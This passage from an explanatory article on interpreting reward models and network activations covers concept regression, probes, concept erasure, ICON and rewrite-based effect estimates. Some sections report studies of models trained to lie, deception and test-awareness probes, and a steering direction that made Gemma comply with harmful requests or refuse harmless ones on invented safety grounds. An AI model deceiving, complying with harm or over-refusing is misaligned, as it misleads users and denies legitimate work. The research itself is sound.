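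The 45% figure depends on which defendants one compares. According to the published coefficients, a man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and does not reoffend has an 18% chance of a higher score if he is white and 26% if he is Black, which is 45% more. If he has ten prior offences, the chances are 76% and 84%, which is only 10% more.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) challenged the coefficient itself in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, mainly because of how the regression handled age. The guide to COMPAS presents the score as a weighted sum that includes age. If that were true, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, since they belong to people with no criminal record whose first arrest was at their current age. In the data, these scores form a curve. Rudin and colleagues estimated in the 2018 preprint that the score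 for general reoffending falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

ProPublica divided defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), and its regression treats everyone within a band as the same age. (The preprint wrongly stated that ProPublica had assumed a straight line, and the published article corrects this.) The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and both ages fall in the middle band. On the estimated curve, a 27-year-old scores 0.34 points more than a 33-year-old with the same record. The regression can credit some of that gap to race, just as the earlier regression credited helpfulness with the step in the response to length.

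Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Boosted trees, which can fit almost any shape, had a typical error of 0.521 points without race and 0.506 with it. Rudin and colleagues hypothesised that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues' results make ProPublica's coefficient doubtful, but they don't show that the true effect is zero. Adding race reduced the error slightly in all eight of their comparisons, and when race correlates with the other predictors, this gain can be small even if race has a substantial weight. They had no access to defendants' answers about work, education and drug use, and acknowledge that they can't verify their reconstruction. A more direct test would be to repeat ProPublica's regression with a smooth curve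 for age and see how much the coefficient on race falls. None of this affects ProPublica's separate finding that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been scored as higher risk, compared with 23% of white ones. Rudin and colleagues object, however, that this comparison ignores differences in age and criminal history.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, the score's relationship with criminal history became somewhat clearer, so their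 earlier finding that criminal history hardly mattered may have come partly from measuring it badly.

### Checking for structured errors

Adding the product of two concepts to a regression can test whether they interact. In Birnbaum's neuroticism data, the linear model has an R² of 0.865 but misses that the effect of B changes sign depending on A. Adding A × B raises R² to 1. The weight on B alone is then its effect when A is 0, and its effect at other values of A also depends on the weight on the product.

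Products can also mislead when concepts rise and fall together. If length and helpfulness follow normal distributions and correlate at 0.9, then length × helpfulness correlates at 0.95 with length squared. A reward model that responds less and less to extra length could therefore appear to combine length with helpfulness. Including the squares as well helps tell these cases apart, but it takes more data. The number of products also grows quickly, from 15 for six concepts to 3,741 for the 87 attributes that Cao and colleagues used.

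A broader check is to give a flexible method the same concepts and compare its accuracy on new data with the linear model's. In the analysis of COMPAS without race, boosted trees had a squared error 17% smaller than the linear model's, even though the researchers had already removed the age curve. This suggests that the remaining features don't simply add up either. The comparison doesn't show which features are responsible, so the researcher still has to look at the errors.

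Plotting the errors against each concept reveals a bend, because the errors are mostly positive in some parts of the range and mostly negative in others, but it can miss an interaction entirely. In the neuroticism data, the linear model's error is (A − 4.5) × (2 − B), which averages zero at every value of A and every value of B. The pattern appears only when the errors are plotted against A separately for each value of B. They rise with A when B is 1 and fall when B is 3.

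Reading the inputs where the regression has its largest errors also helps. When the regression is fitted to human judgments, some of these errors come from lapses of attention, but a network that always gives the same output for the same input has no such lapses.

This is how McGrath and colleagues found the 12 positions mentioned earlier, in which Black's queen could be taken. They looked at the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 out of 30,000, and these 12 were all the ones where their probe for Stockfish's score was too favourable to White. Differences in how AlphaZero and Stockfish search may explain these errors. Stockfish searches deeper when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula can leave out a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe probably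 picked up that information from the network's activations.

The pattern in the 12 positions is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if White could take the queen in half of all positions, the chance of this in all 12 would be 1 in 4,096. McGrath and colleagues also report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried, and that they did not adjust the cutoff. Still, a person looking for something in common among a dozen chess positions can consider hundreds of features, and one may fit by luck. McGrath and colleagues expect many large errors elsewhere to be plain failures of the regression. It is best to treat a pattern found this way as a new concept, which the researcher can score automatically, add to the regression and test on positions that were not used to find it.

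## What does it show if a concept can be read from the activations?

The 12 chess positions with a capturable queen came from the errors of a linear probe that predicted Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations. An accurate probe shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but the network uses the concept only if changing that information inside the network would change the output. Probes are often accurate even for concepts the network doesn't use.

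A probe can predict a concept that the network doesn't represent if that concept correlates with one it does. Suppose one activation in the invented reward model equals the answer's length and no activation responds to helpfulness itself. A probe can still predict helpfulness as 0.9 × length, with an R² of 0.81 on new answers of the same kind. A researcher might then conclude that the reward model represents helpfulness, when it represents only length.

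A concept can also be represented in its own right and have no effect on the output. A reward model built from a language model may keep activations that identify which language an answer is written in. If the final layer, which computes the score, gives these activations a weight of zero, a probe can identify the language perfectly even though the language never affects the score. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, describe a similar case in which a unit in a bird image classifier may be active when wings are visible, yet removing it hardly changes how the network classifies birds with different wings.

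The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' locations affected the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. In the last layers, probes read the count accurately from the same locations, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer. By then, the network had probably copied the count to the place where it forms its answer.

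### Random labels and erased concepts

Early critics of probing worried that a probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network had learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels, which it could do only by memorising words. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random labels, so its accuracy on parts of speech was much weaker evidence of what ELMo had learned. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity.

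When concepts correlate, a probe can have high selectivity for one concept while reading activations that encode another. In the invented example, a probe that reads only the length activation could not learn random labels, so its selectivity for helpfulness would be high. The control detects probes that are too powerful, but it does not detect that this probe uses length as a stand-in for helpfulness. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

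Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested more directly whether a network uses a property. Their method, *Amnesic Probing* (2020), removes the property from the activations and measures how the network's behaviour changes. To remove it, they fitted a linear probe, deleted the direction it found, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could recover the property. They found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the task.

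Many later researchers deleted only the first direction. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* why that is not enough. Suppose a network stores the same number in two activations and the probe happens to read the first. Deleting the first activation ruins the probe, but a new probe can read the number from the second. The network's behaviour collapses if it relies on the first copy and stays the same if it relies on the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs the number, because the second activation still stores it.

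Jiang found the same pattern in small networks trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. Deleting one direction reduced one network's accuracy by close to a third, yet a refitted probe was as accurate as before. In other cases the deletion had almost no effect, and a refitted probe again recovered the concept. But erasing the concept completely reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

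Complete erasure can also mislead when concepts are correlated. In the invented example, erasing everything that predicts helpfulness means erasing the length activation. The score would then stop responding to length, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the reward model had been using helpfulness. The method is informative only if it removes the intended concept without removing its correlates, which is hard when they overlap this much.

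A probe's weights are no substitute for these experiments. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%, so the difference between the first two groups is less certain than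 it appears from the first figures.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a cleaner separation in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing features that affected only the probe never changed the model's top prediction, while removing features that affected only the output always changed it and barely changed the probe's score.

### The ICON study

*Probing the Probes* (2025), one of several works to show how far correlation can mislead a probe, constructed probes for image networks that classified accurately while relying entirely on spurious correlations. In August 2026, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues proposed a remedy in *ICON decomposition*. Whereas a probe predicts one concept at a time from the activations, ICON regresses a whole layer's activations on the concepts and measures how much of the variation each concept accounts for, given all the others.

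The first step uses partial least squares, a method that finds a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It then subtracts this shared component from both the concepts and the activations, and repeats the process until a new component would add almost nothing.

The second step divides the credit for each component among the original concepts. As the invented example showed, how much a concept raises R² depends on when it enters the regression. ICON enters the concepts in order of their weight in the component, largest first. The first concept is credited with all the variation it can account for, the next with only what it adds, and so on. ICON also reports the variation that no listed concept accounts for.

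Rane and colleagues tested the method on 90 small networks trained on simulated images. Only 15 of the 100 concepts affected the images, and the researchers could calculate each concept's true importance because they controlled how the images were made. Other concepts had no effect but correlated with one that did. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the measured importance of these irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with probes and at most 1.2 with ICON.

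The researchers also compared ICON with seven other methods, using an error measure that runs from 0 for perfect recovery of the true importances to 1 for complete disagreement:

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output (a single number) | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The best other method for the output was an ordinary regression, with each concept's importance measured by how far R² falls when that concept is removed. (Rane and colleagues call this drop partial R², which differs slightly from the partial R² used in sensitivity analysis.) ICON's advantage is therefore in layers with many activations. It does not improve on ordinary regression for single numbers such as a reward model's score or AlphaZero's evaluation.

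A second experiment used a network that classifies skin lesions, trained only on images without the dark border of a microscope lens. The researchers then pasted such borders into test images, mostly or entirely those of melanomas, creating correlations of up to 0.94 between the border and the diagnosis. The network could not have learned to rely on the border, but the linear probe gave the border up to 12% of the total importance. ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. ICON did detect the border in early layers, as it should, since the border is visible in the image. This signal faded toward the output, but it persisted in a network trained to exploit the border.

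ICON also gave plausible results on real brain scans, where nobody knows the true answer. For a network that estimates age from a scan, the probe ranked employment status, which varies with age, highest after age itself. ICON gave employment status almost no importance. A separate statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the network's estimate after accounting for age and seven other concepts. ICON attributed 77% of the variation in the estimate to age and left about 22% unexplained.

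### What the allocation rule assumes

When two concepts overlap, the data do not determine how to divide the variation they share. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this and call their rule a convention chosen to reduce false positives. Using it means assuming that the concept with the strongest link is responsible for all the variation it shares with weaker ones. In the original invented example, the rule gives the right answer because length has the stronger link and helpfulness has no effect.

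Now suppose that the reward model uses both:

score = 0.6 × length + 0.4 × helpfulness

With r = 0.9, length correlates slightly more strongly with the score, so it enters first. It gets 97% of the explained variation and helpfulness gets 3%, even though helpfulness has two-thirds of length's weight. Swapping the two weights would swap the percentages. Measuring each concept by the drop in R² when that concept is removed avoids this reversal. It leaves about 90% of the explained variation unassigned, but this at least makes the overlap visible.

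Measurement error can make the wrong concept enter the regression first. In the earlier case, the reward model responds only to helpfulness, the word count is exact, and the helpfulness ratings have a reliability of 0.8. The ratings correlate with true helpfulness at 0.894, and length correlates with it at 0.9, so length enters first and receives 91% of the explained variation.

The simulation could not reveal the first of these problems, because the 15 concepts that affected the images were independent of one another. Its irrelevant concepts also correlated at no more than 0.6 with the ones that mattered. ICON is a good way to screen out concepts that merely accompany a stronger one, but a low score doesn't show that the network ignores a concept. Rane and colleagues recommend checking ICON's findings with further tests, since ICON is purely observational.

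### When the data change

If a probe reads a correlate of a concept, it should fail on data where the two differ. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to produce such a failure. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted to those conversations could be reading either one, as in the earlier case of r = 1.

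Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe fitted on allies had an AUC of 0.006 on rivals, where guessing scores 0.5, so it ranked nearly every case backwards. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be read from the activations, and the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. That probe had tracked something closer to the answer the model was trained to give. The second probe had about twice as many examples to learn from. The prompt also stated the truth outright, so the second probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt.

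Fitting on a wider range of situations helps, but only with confusions the researcher has anticipated. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found directions in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from false answers and ethical from unethical ones. The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After a few exchanges both directions had reversed, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The researchers suspected that they had found a direction for the answer the model considers correct to give, which is normally the factual one.

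Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the factuality direction with opposite-day examples included. The refitted direction remained stable for general science questions, even late in a long conversation. But in a role-play in which the model described the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god, the direction still reversed for questions about those subjects. Replaying a scripted conversation that the model had not written had a similar effect. They treat this as a problem of construct validity.

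A probe's score can depend more on how the researcher words the prompts than on which model is tested. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a common measure of whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers take the average activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use, and check how well the resulting direction separates other examples. Noël built 36 versions from different wordings and applied them to four sizes of the same model family. The score correlated with model size at +0.94 with one wording and −0.82 with another. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. Four models are very few, and Noël designed the wordings for the experiment, but two published studies with opposite findings both fall within the range of Noël's results. Natarajan,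 Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, similarly found that the choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well probes detected deception.

When a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain the information it was trained to detect. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes did worse on unfamiliar datasets, but probes fitted to each dataset separately still worked well, so the link between activations and correctness had changed between datasets. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) restricted deception probes to a few of the main directions in which the activations vary. With the right choice of directions, the probes did almost as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets.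 Choosing the directions is harder without access to the new data. When a language model picked them from examples, it closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on another.

Refitting the probe can mislead in a different way. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B the bit game under 14 versions of its instructions. A single truth probe fitted under one further version scored at least 0.875 on all 14. But when Jayabahu fitted a new probe for each version, the AUC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own would suggest that some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that even a drop in accuracy is ambiguous. If a probe's R² falls from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data, the network may represent the concept less well, or the new data may contain less information about it.

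### The preference vector

Gilg and colleagues make the strongest case that a probe can read something like a preference. Their probe predicted Gemma-3-27B's fitted utilities for held-out tasks with a correlation of 0.87, and they tested several other explanations for its success.

If the model usually prefers fiction to tax fraud, a probe that detects only the topic will predict its choices. This probe seems to detect more than that, because the correlation was still 0.83 on topics left out of the fitting. It was also higher than that of a baseline probe fitted to a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a text is about.

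A stricter test kept the task the same and changed the character the model was playing. The researchers took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless rewrite on the same topic, and supplied a response that carried out the request. They then compared the two probe scores at the end of the response:

| Harmful score minus harmless score | Default assistant | "Evil" persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
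| Baseline probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

A probe that detected only harmful content would give similar results in both columns. The gap in the Gemma probe's scores reversed, while the text encoder's only shrank, so the text's description of the situation does not easily explain the reversal. However, the researchers had fitted the text encoder baseline to the same utilities, so it isn't purely descriptive, and its scores for true and false statements also reversed when the prompt told the model to lie. The reversal for harmful tasks was clear only in Gemma at the end of the response. At the end of the user's message, and in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap shrank without changing sign.

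Results from smaller changes to the text support the same interpretation. The researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the score for the matching task rose more than the score for any of the other 49.

The steering experiment described earlier moved Gemma's choice from about 1% to 99%, which suggests that the network uses the signal the probe reads. Steering along a random direction of the same size had no effect. The probe's direction had the most influence at layer 23, although the probe predicted other personas and new data best at around layer 32. Jiang likewise found that the layer where a concept is easiest to read is often not the layer where deleting it does the most damage.

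Steering shows that the signal can control the choice when researchers alter it, but not how much the model relies on it otherwise. When Gilg and colleagues deleted the direction, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. By Jiang's argument, this doesn't show that the model can choose without the information, because other directions may carry it too. They evidently do, since the researchers could afterward fit new probes that predicted preferences on similar tasks almost as well, although these no longer worked across topics. Erasing the information completely would be a better test. It would also help explain the puzzling result that deleting random directions changed more choices than deleting the probe's direction.

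The probe was even more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.946, but steering shifted Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering may work differently in Qwen's architecture, which sends each word through only some parts of the network.

The evil persona chose whichever task the researchers boosted, including harmless ones. This is evidence against the direction representing obedience to the persona prompt, because strengthening obedience should have pushed the evil persona toward harmful tasks. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't exclude every explanation of this kind. For instance, the direction might mark a task as the one to do now, which would control the choice without being an evaluation of the task.

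The direction also affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it throughout a prompt raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made the model refuse harmless requests on invented safety grounds. Adding enough of it made the model turn down some work as beneath it. The direction may therefore represent something broader than preference, or it may be one part of a more general attitude to whatever the prompt contains.

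### Whose preferences does the probe read?

Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe on the default assistant and applied it to six other characters that Gemma was instructed to play. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe's scores had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. The two characters therefore share some of the same internal signal, and the probe does more than reproduce the assistant's preferences. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so the probe doesn't capture most of the evil persona's ranking.

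If one agent with fixed preferences were playing every character, probes fitted on different characters should all be biased toward that agent's hidden ranking. Gilg and colleagues looked for this shared bias and did not find it. When they applied a probe fitted on one character to another, its errors were biased toward the first character's preferences. The default assistant was no more central than several other characters.

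Sharing may also depend on how the character was created. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, which changes the network's weights. The original assistant's probe then had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and a probe fitted on the sadist had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe had worked well on its own character.

A statement about what "the model" values therefore needs to name the character and how it was produced. The evidence supports the claim that Gemma-3-27B, as the default assistant, ranks harmful tasks below harmless ones, but not the broader claim that Gemma-3-27B values harmlessness, because a paragraph of instructions reverses the ranking in the same network. If fine-tuning replaced an assistant's preferences, as it did in Qwen, a probe fitted before the change could keep producing scores that no longer predict what the model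 will choose.

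## Does changing one concept at a time give a truer answer?

Editing a network's activations shows whether it uses an internal signal. A researcher can also edit the network's input, as Grietzer and Turner did with their mazes. This measures a concept's causal effect, which is the change in output when only that concept changes. It worked well for the numbers and names that Blumer and colleagues used, because those are short enough to edit without changing anything else. A 300-word answer is much harder to edit this way, since making it more helpful usually changes its length, tone and structure too.

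### Why comparing groups of answers doesn't work

One shortcut is to sort existing answers by whether they have the concept, then compare the two groups' average scores. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive method. The difference in averages includes the effect of everything else that differs between the groups. For example, if negative film reviews tend to have more typos than positive ones, a reward model that penalises typos will appear to reward positive sentiment.

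If both concepts in the invented example follow normal distributions, omitted-variable bias makes the more helpful half of the answers score 1.44 points higher on average than the less helpful half, even though the true effect of helpfulness is 0.

A regression can correct for the concepts on its list. An edited answer needs no such list, because it shares with the original everything that the edit left alone, including concepts nobody has thought of. If R is the reward model's score, the quantity of interest is

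average effect = average of [R(answer with the concept) − R(same answer without it)]

Only one of the two versions normally exists, so someone has to write the other.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues ask a language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite an answer while changing only one thing, such as its length. But GPT-4o also corrects typos, tidies formatting and drifts toward its own style, and the reward model may respond to any of these changes.

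Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, restoring the original state of the concept, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Both have then been through GPT-4o, so the tidying affects both scores. For each answer, the estimate is

- if the original has the concept: R(concept removed, then restored) − R(concept removed)
- if the original lacks it: R(concept added) − R(concept added, then removed)

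RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, averages these differences over the dataset.

One of the paper's examples is a short answer explaining why it feels good to shake one's limbs after stretching. The original scored 0.113 and GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.127, which suggests that length raises the score by 0.013. GPT-4o then shortened the longer version, and the score rose to 0.138. Comparing the two rewrites suggests that length lowers the score by 0.011. The original contained a leftover placeholder for a web link that is missing from the final version, and tidying of this kind may explain why the final version scored higher than the original.

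Reber and colleagues also print eight randomly chosen answers from the same experiment, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. On average across the eight, longer answers score 0.019 higher when measured with single rewrites and 0.002 higher with double rewrites. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length, but the researchers also found large differences between the two methods in the full dataset.

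The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction. GPT-4o must be just as likely to fix typos when it makes a review negative as when it makes one positive. The other is that side effects add to the score without interacting with the concept, so that

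R = (part that depends on the concept) + (part that depends on the side effects)

The proof is that both rewrites contain side effects drawn from the same distribution, so the second part of each score has the same average. Subtracting one score from the other removes that part, on average, and leaves the effect of the concept.

If the second assumption fails, RATE measures the effect in rewritten text instead of the original. Suppose a reward model scores polite answers 2 points higher than rude ones when the spelling is correct, but only 1 point higher when there are many typos. In a dataset full of typos, the true effect of politeness is 1 point. RATE would return 2, because GPT-4o has fixed the typos in both texts that RATE compares.

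The assumption about direction is the weaker of the two, as one of the paper's own examples shows. To make a positive text negative, GPT-4o changed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do into what it "is unable to" do. The reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. RATE attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites entirely to sentiment. But the negative version is probably also false, and the reward model may have scored it lower for that reason.

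Reber and colleagues suggest checking whether the second rewrite returns the scores to their original values. This check detects one-way changes, such as corrected typos. Here the score returned almost exactly to its original value, but the check can't detect a side effect that appears and disappears with the concept.

The same problem affects helpfulness and length. In the invented example, suppose GPT-4o's helpful versions are half a standard deviation longer than the average answer and its unhelpful versions half a standard deviation shorter. RATE would give helpfulness an effect of 1 point, although the reward model responds only to length. Measuring the length of every rewrite would expose this side effect, but a researcher has to think of measuring it, which brings back some of the dependence on a list.

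### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew, or could safely assume, the right answer. In one, film reviews that began with a vowel also contained typos. The opening letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score, but typos might. One review began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" and scored 0.064. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Picture being asked by your date", which scored 0.096, and then back to "Imagine being asked", which scored 0.095. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 0.032, while comparing the two rewrites gives a drop of only 0.001.

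This test is less demanding than it looks, because RATE gives an estimate near zero when a rewrite fails to change the concept, whether or not the concept has an effect. The paper prints three randomly chosen reviews that originally began with a vowel. In two of them, GPT-4o fixed the typos but left a vowel at the start ("Up until" became "Until"). A researcher therefore needs to confirm that the rewrites changed the concept before taking a small estimate as evidence that the concept has no effect.

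Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. The classifier is very accurate, so a review's length should have almost no effect on how positive the classifier rates it. The researchers drew 11 samples of about 9,000 film reviews each. Across the samples, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to 0%. Once length and sentiment were correlated, the naive method found a large effect of length, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

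In the last of those samples, every long review is positive and every short one is negative. A regression on length and sentiment could not separate their effects, as in the earlier case of r = 1. Rewriting reviews can, because it creates the long negative and short positive reviews that the sample lacks.

The researchers also measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score in samples where helpful answers were increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate grew with the correlation, while the rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, and double rewrites varied less than single ones. The steady estimates show that the correlation in the dataset isn't distorting them, but the true effect is unknown. If GPT-4o makes an answer more complex whenever it makes it more helpful, the estimate could be wrong by the same amount in every sample.

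### How much length bias is real?

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to reward models that developers use. One of them, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, had been reported to favour long answers. The naive method gave a larger estimate of this bias than RATE did, and the researchers suggest that the earlier reports may partly reflect correlations in the test data. Long answers in a dataset often differ from short ones in other ways, such as how much information they contain.

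Another developer had built a reward model, OffsetBias, to correct several of FsfairX's suspected biases. According to RATE, OffsetBias removed the remaining preference for length but also penalised complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complexity. This is useful for repairing reward models, because overestimating a bias can lead developers to overcorrect it.

The finding depends on what "longer" means in practice. GPT-4o's final version of the stretching answer kept all the main points in fewer words, so RATE's estimate for length is closer to the effect of wordiness with the content held fixed than to the effect of adding content. A reward model could ignore wordiness and still give higher scores to answers that are longer because they contain more.

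### The instruction defines the concept

RATE measures whatever concept the rewriting instruction makes the language model change. Reber and colleagues contrast asking for a more helpful answer with asking for one that is more helpful because it provides "additional relevant information or clarification". These instructions produce different rewrites, so RATE measures a different concept with each. The researchers see this as an advantage because ordinary language can state precisely what to change, but they also describe repeatedly reading the rewrites and revising the instructions. Two teams that both report an effect of helpfulness may have measured different things if their instructions differed.

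Some texts have no sensible opposite. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about folding them so that they're "annoyingly the same size". Language models trained for safety can also be less likely to comply when asked to make an answer less helpful. When the text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until the researchers told it not to.

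Rewriting can also destroy information that a second rewrite cannot restore. When asked to make a summary of anxiety treatments less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking," and the score fell from 0.164 to 0.047. When asked to make this helpful again, it asked for more details about the pills, which scored 0.040. RATE therefore calculated that helpfulness lowered this answer's score by 0.007, although the second rewrite had failed to make the answer helpful again. GPT-4o did not see the user's original question during rewriting, which the researchers acknowledge could be a problem for concepts like helpfulness.

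The size of the change matters too. RATE treats each concept as present or absent, so an instruction to make an answer longer doesn't specify how much longer GPT-4o should make it. If GPT-4o doubles the length but improves helpfulness only slightly, length may have the larger effect because it changed more. A regression weight at least has a stated unit. Treating a ranking of RATE effects as a ranking of priorities requires some way to make the changes comparable.

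Reber and colleagues also report separate averages for answers that originally had the concept and answers that lacked it, and the two can differ substantially. For any one pair of texts, adding the concept and removing it must have equal and opposite effects, since the reward model gives each text a single score. The averages differ because they cover different answers. For instance, lengthening a terse answer may raise its score a lot, while shortening a long one lowers its score only a little.

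### Requiring the effect in both directions

*RewardExplainer* deals with side effects differently, using a two-way test. It takes two answers to the same prompt and proposes a behaviour that might explain why one scored higher. It then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. If the rewriting also tidies the text, that tends to raise the score in both cases, so an explanation passes the first test more easily but the second less easily.

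For the reward model FsfairX, the percentages of proposed explanations that passed were:

| Source of the explanation | Adding it | Removing it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes fixed in advance | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| Small model trained on the test results | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 |

Almost two-thirds of GPT-4o's explanations failed at least one test, even though its input included both answers and which one had scored higher. A plausible explanation of why a reward model scored an answer higher is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested it. Training a model on the results of such tests helped a great deal, but about half of its explanations still failed. Some of those may be correct and have failed because the rewrite was poor. Other explanations may pass for the wrong reason. For example, adding detail also makes an answer longer and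 removing it makes the answer shorter, so an explanation based on detail can pass both tests when the score actually depends on length.

### Concepts that cannot change alone

Even a perfect editor may be unable to change one concept without changing others. In McGrath and colleagues' chess example, a queen that the opponent can capture is blocking an attack on its own king. Moving the queen would expose the king to check, and removing the attacking piece would change the material balance. There may be no legal position that differs only in whether the queen can be captured, so it isn't clear what the causal effect of that concept would mean here.

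McGrath and colleagues consider instead changing AlphaZero's activations where a probe can read the concept. Like steering along a preference vector, this would test whether the network uses the concept, but it wouldn't show what happens when the board position changes. It could also put the network into an internal state that no real position produces, and its output might then be meaningless.

Concepts in text can depend on one another in a similar way. An answer that explains more will usually be longer, and a researcher has to decide whether to count the extra length as part of the effect of explaining more. Reber and colleagues don't count it, because they hold that the two versions should differ only in the concept. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead defines an ideal comparison in which changing a concept also changes whatever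 follows from it, and only the background factors stay fixed.

The choice can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that in the invented example each extra unit of helpfulness unavoidably adds 0.9 units of length. The effect of helpfulness is then 0 if length is held fixed and 0.9 if length is allowed to change with it. The 0.9 is the same number that looked like an error when the regression left length out. It is the right number for predicting how scores will change when writers become more helpful, while the 0 is right for describing what the reward model responds to. The value of a chess queen, discussed earlier, involves the same choice.

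Srivastava and colleagues consider ideal comparisons intractable for text, and they accept that a language model's approximations will change other attributes too. They want to train better reward models, so they neutralise these changes in the training data. They take a pair of answers that differ in, say, clarity, attach both to an unrelated question, and label the result a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the reward model learns not to favour one for features such as length that changed along with clarity. Training on these ties, along with pairs that teach the model to respond to real improvements, raised average accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.4%. This shows that imperfect rewrites can be useful for training, which is a lower standard than measuring an effect accurately.

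A similar check could help with measurement. If the gap between two rewrites is just as large when both are paired with an unrelated question, the gap probably doesn't come from how well they answer the original question.

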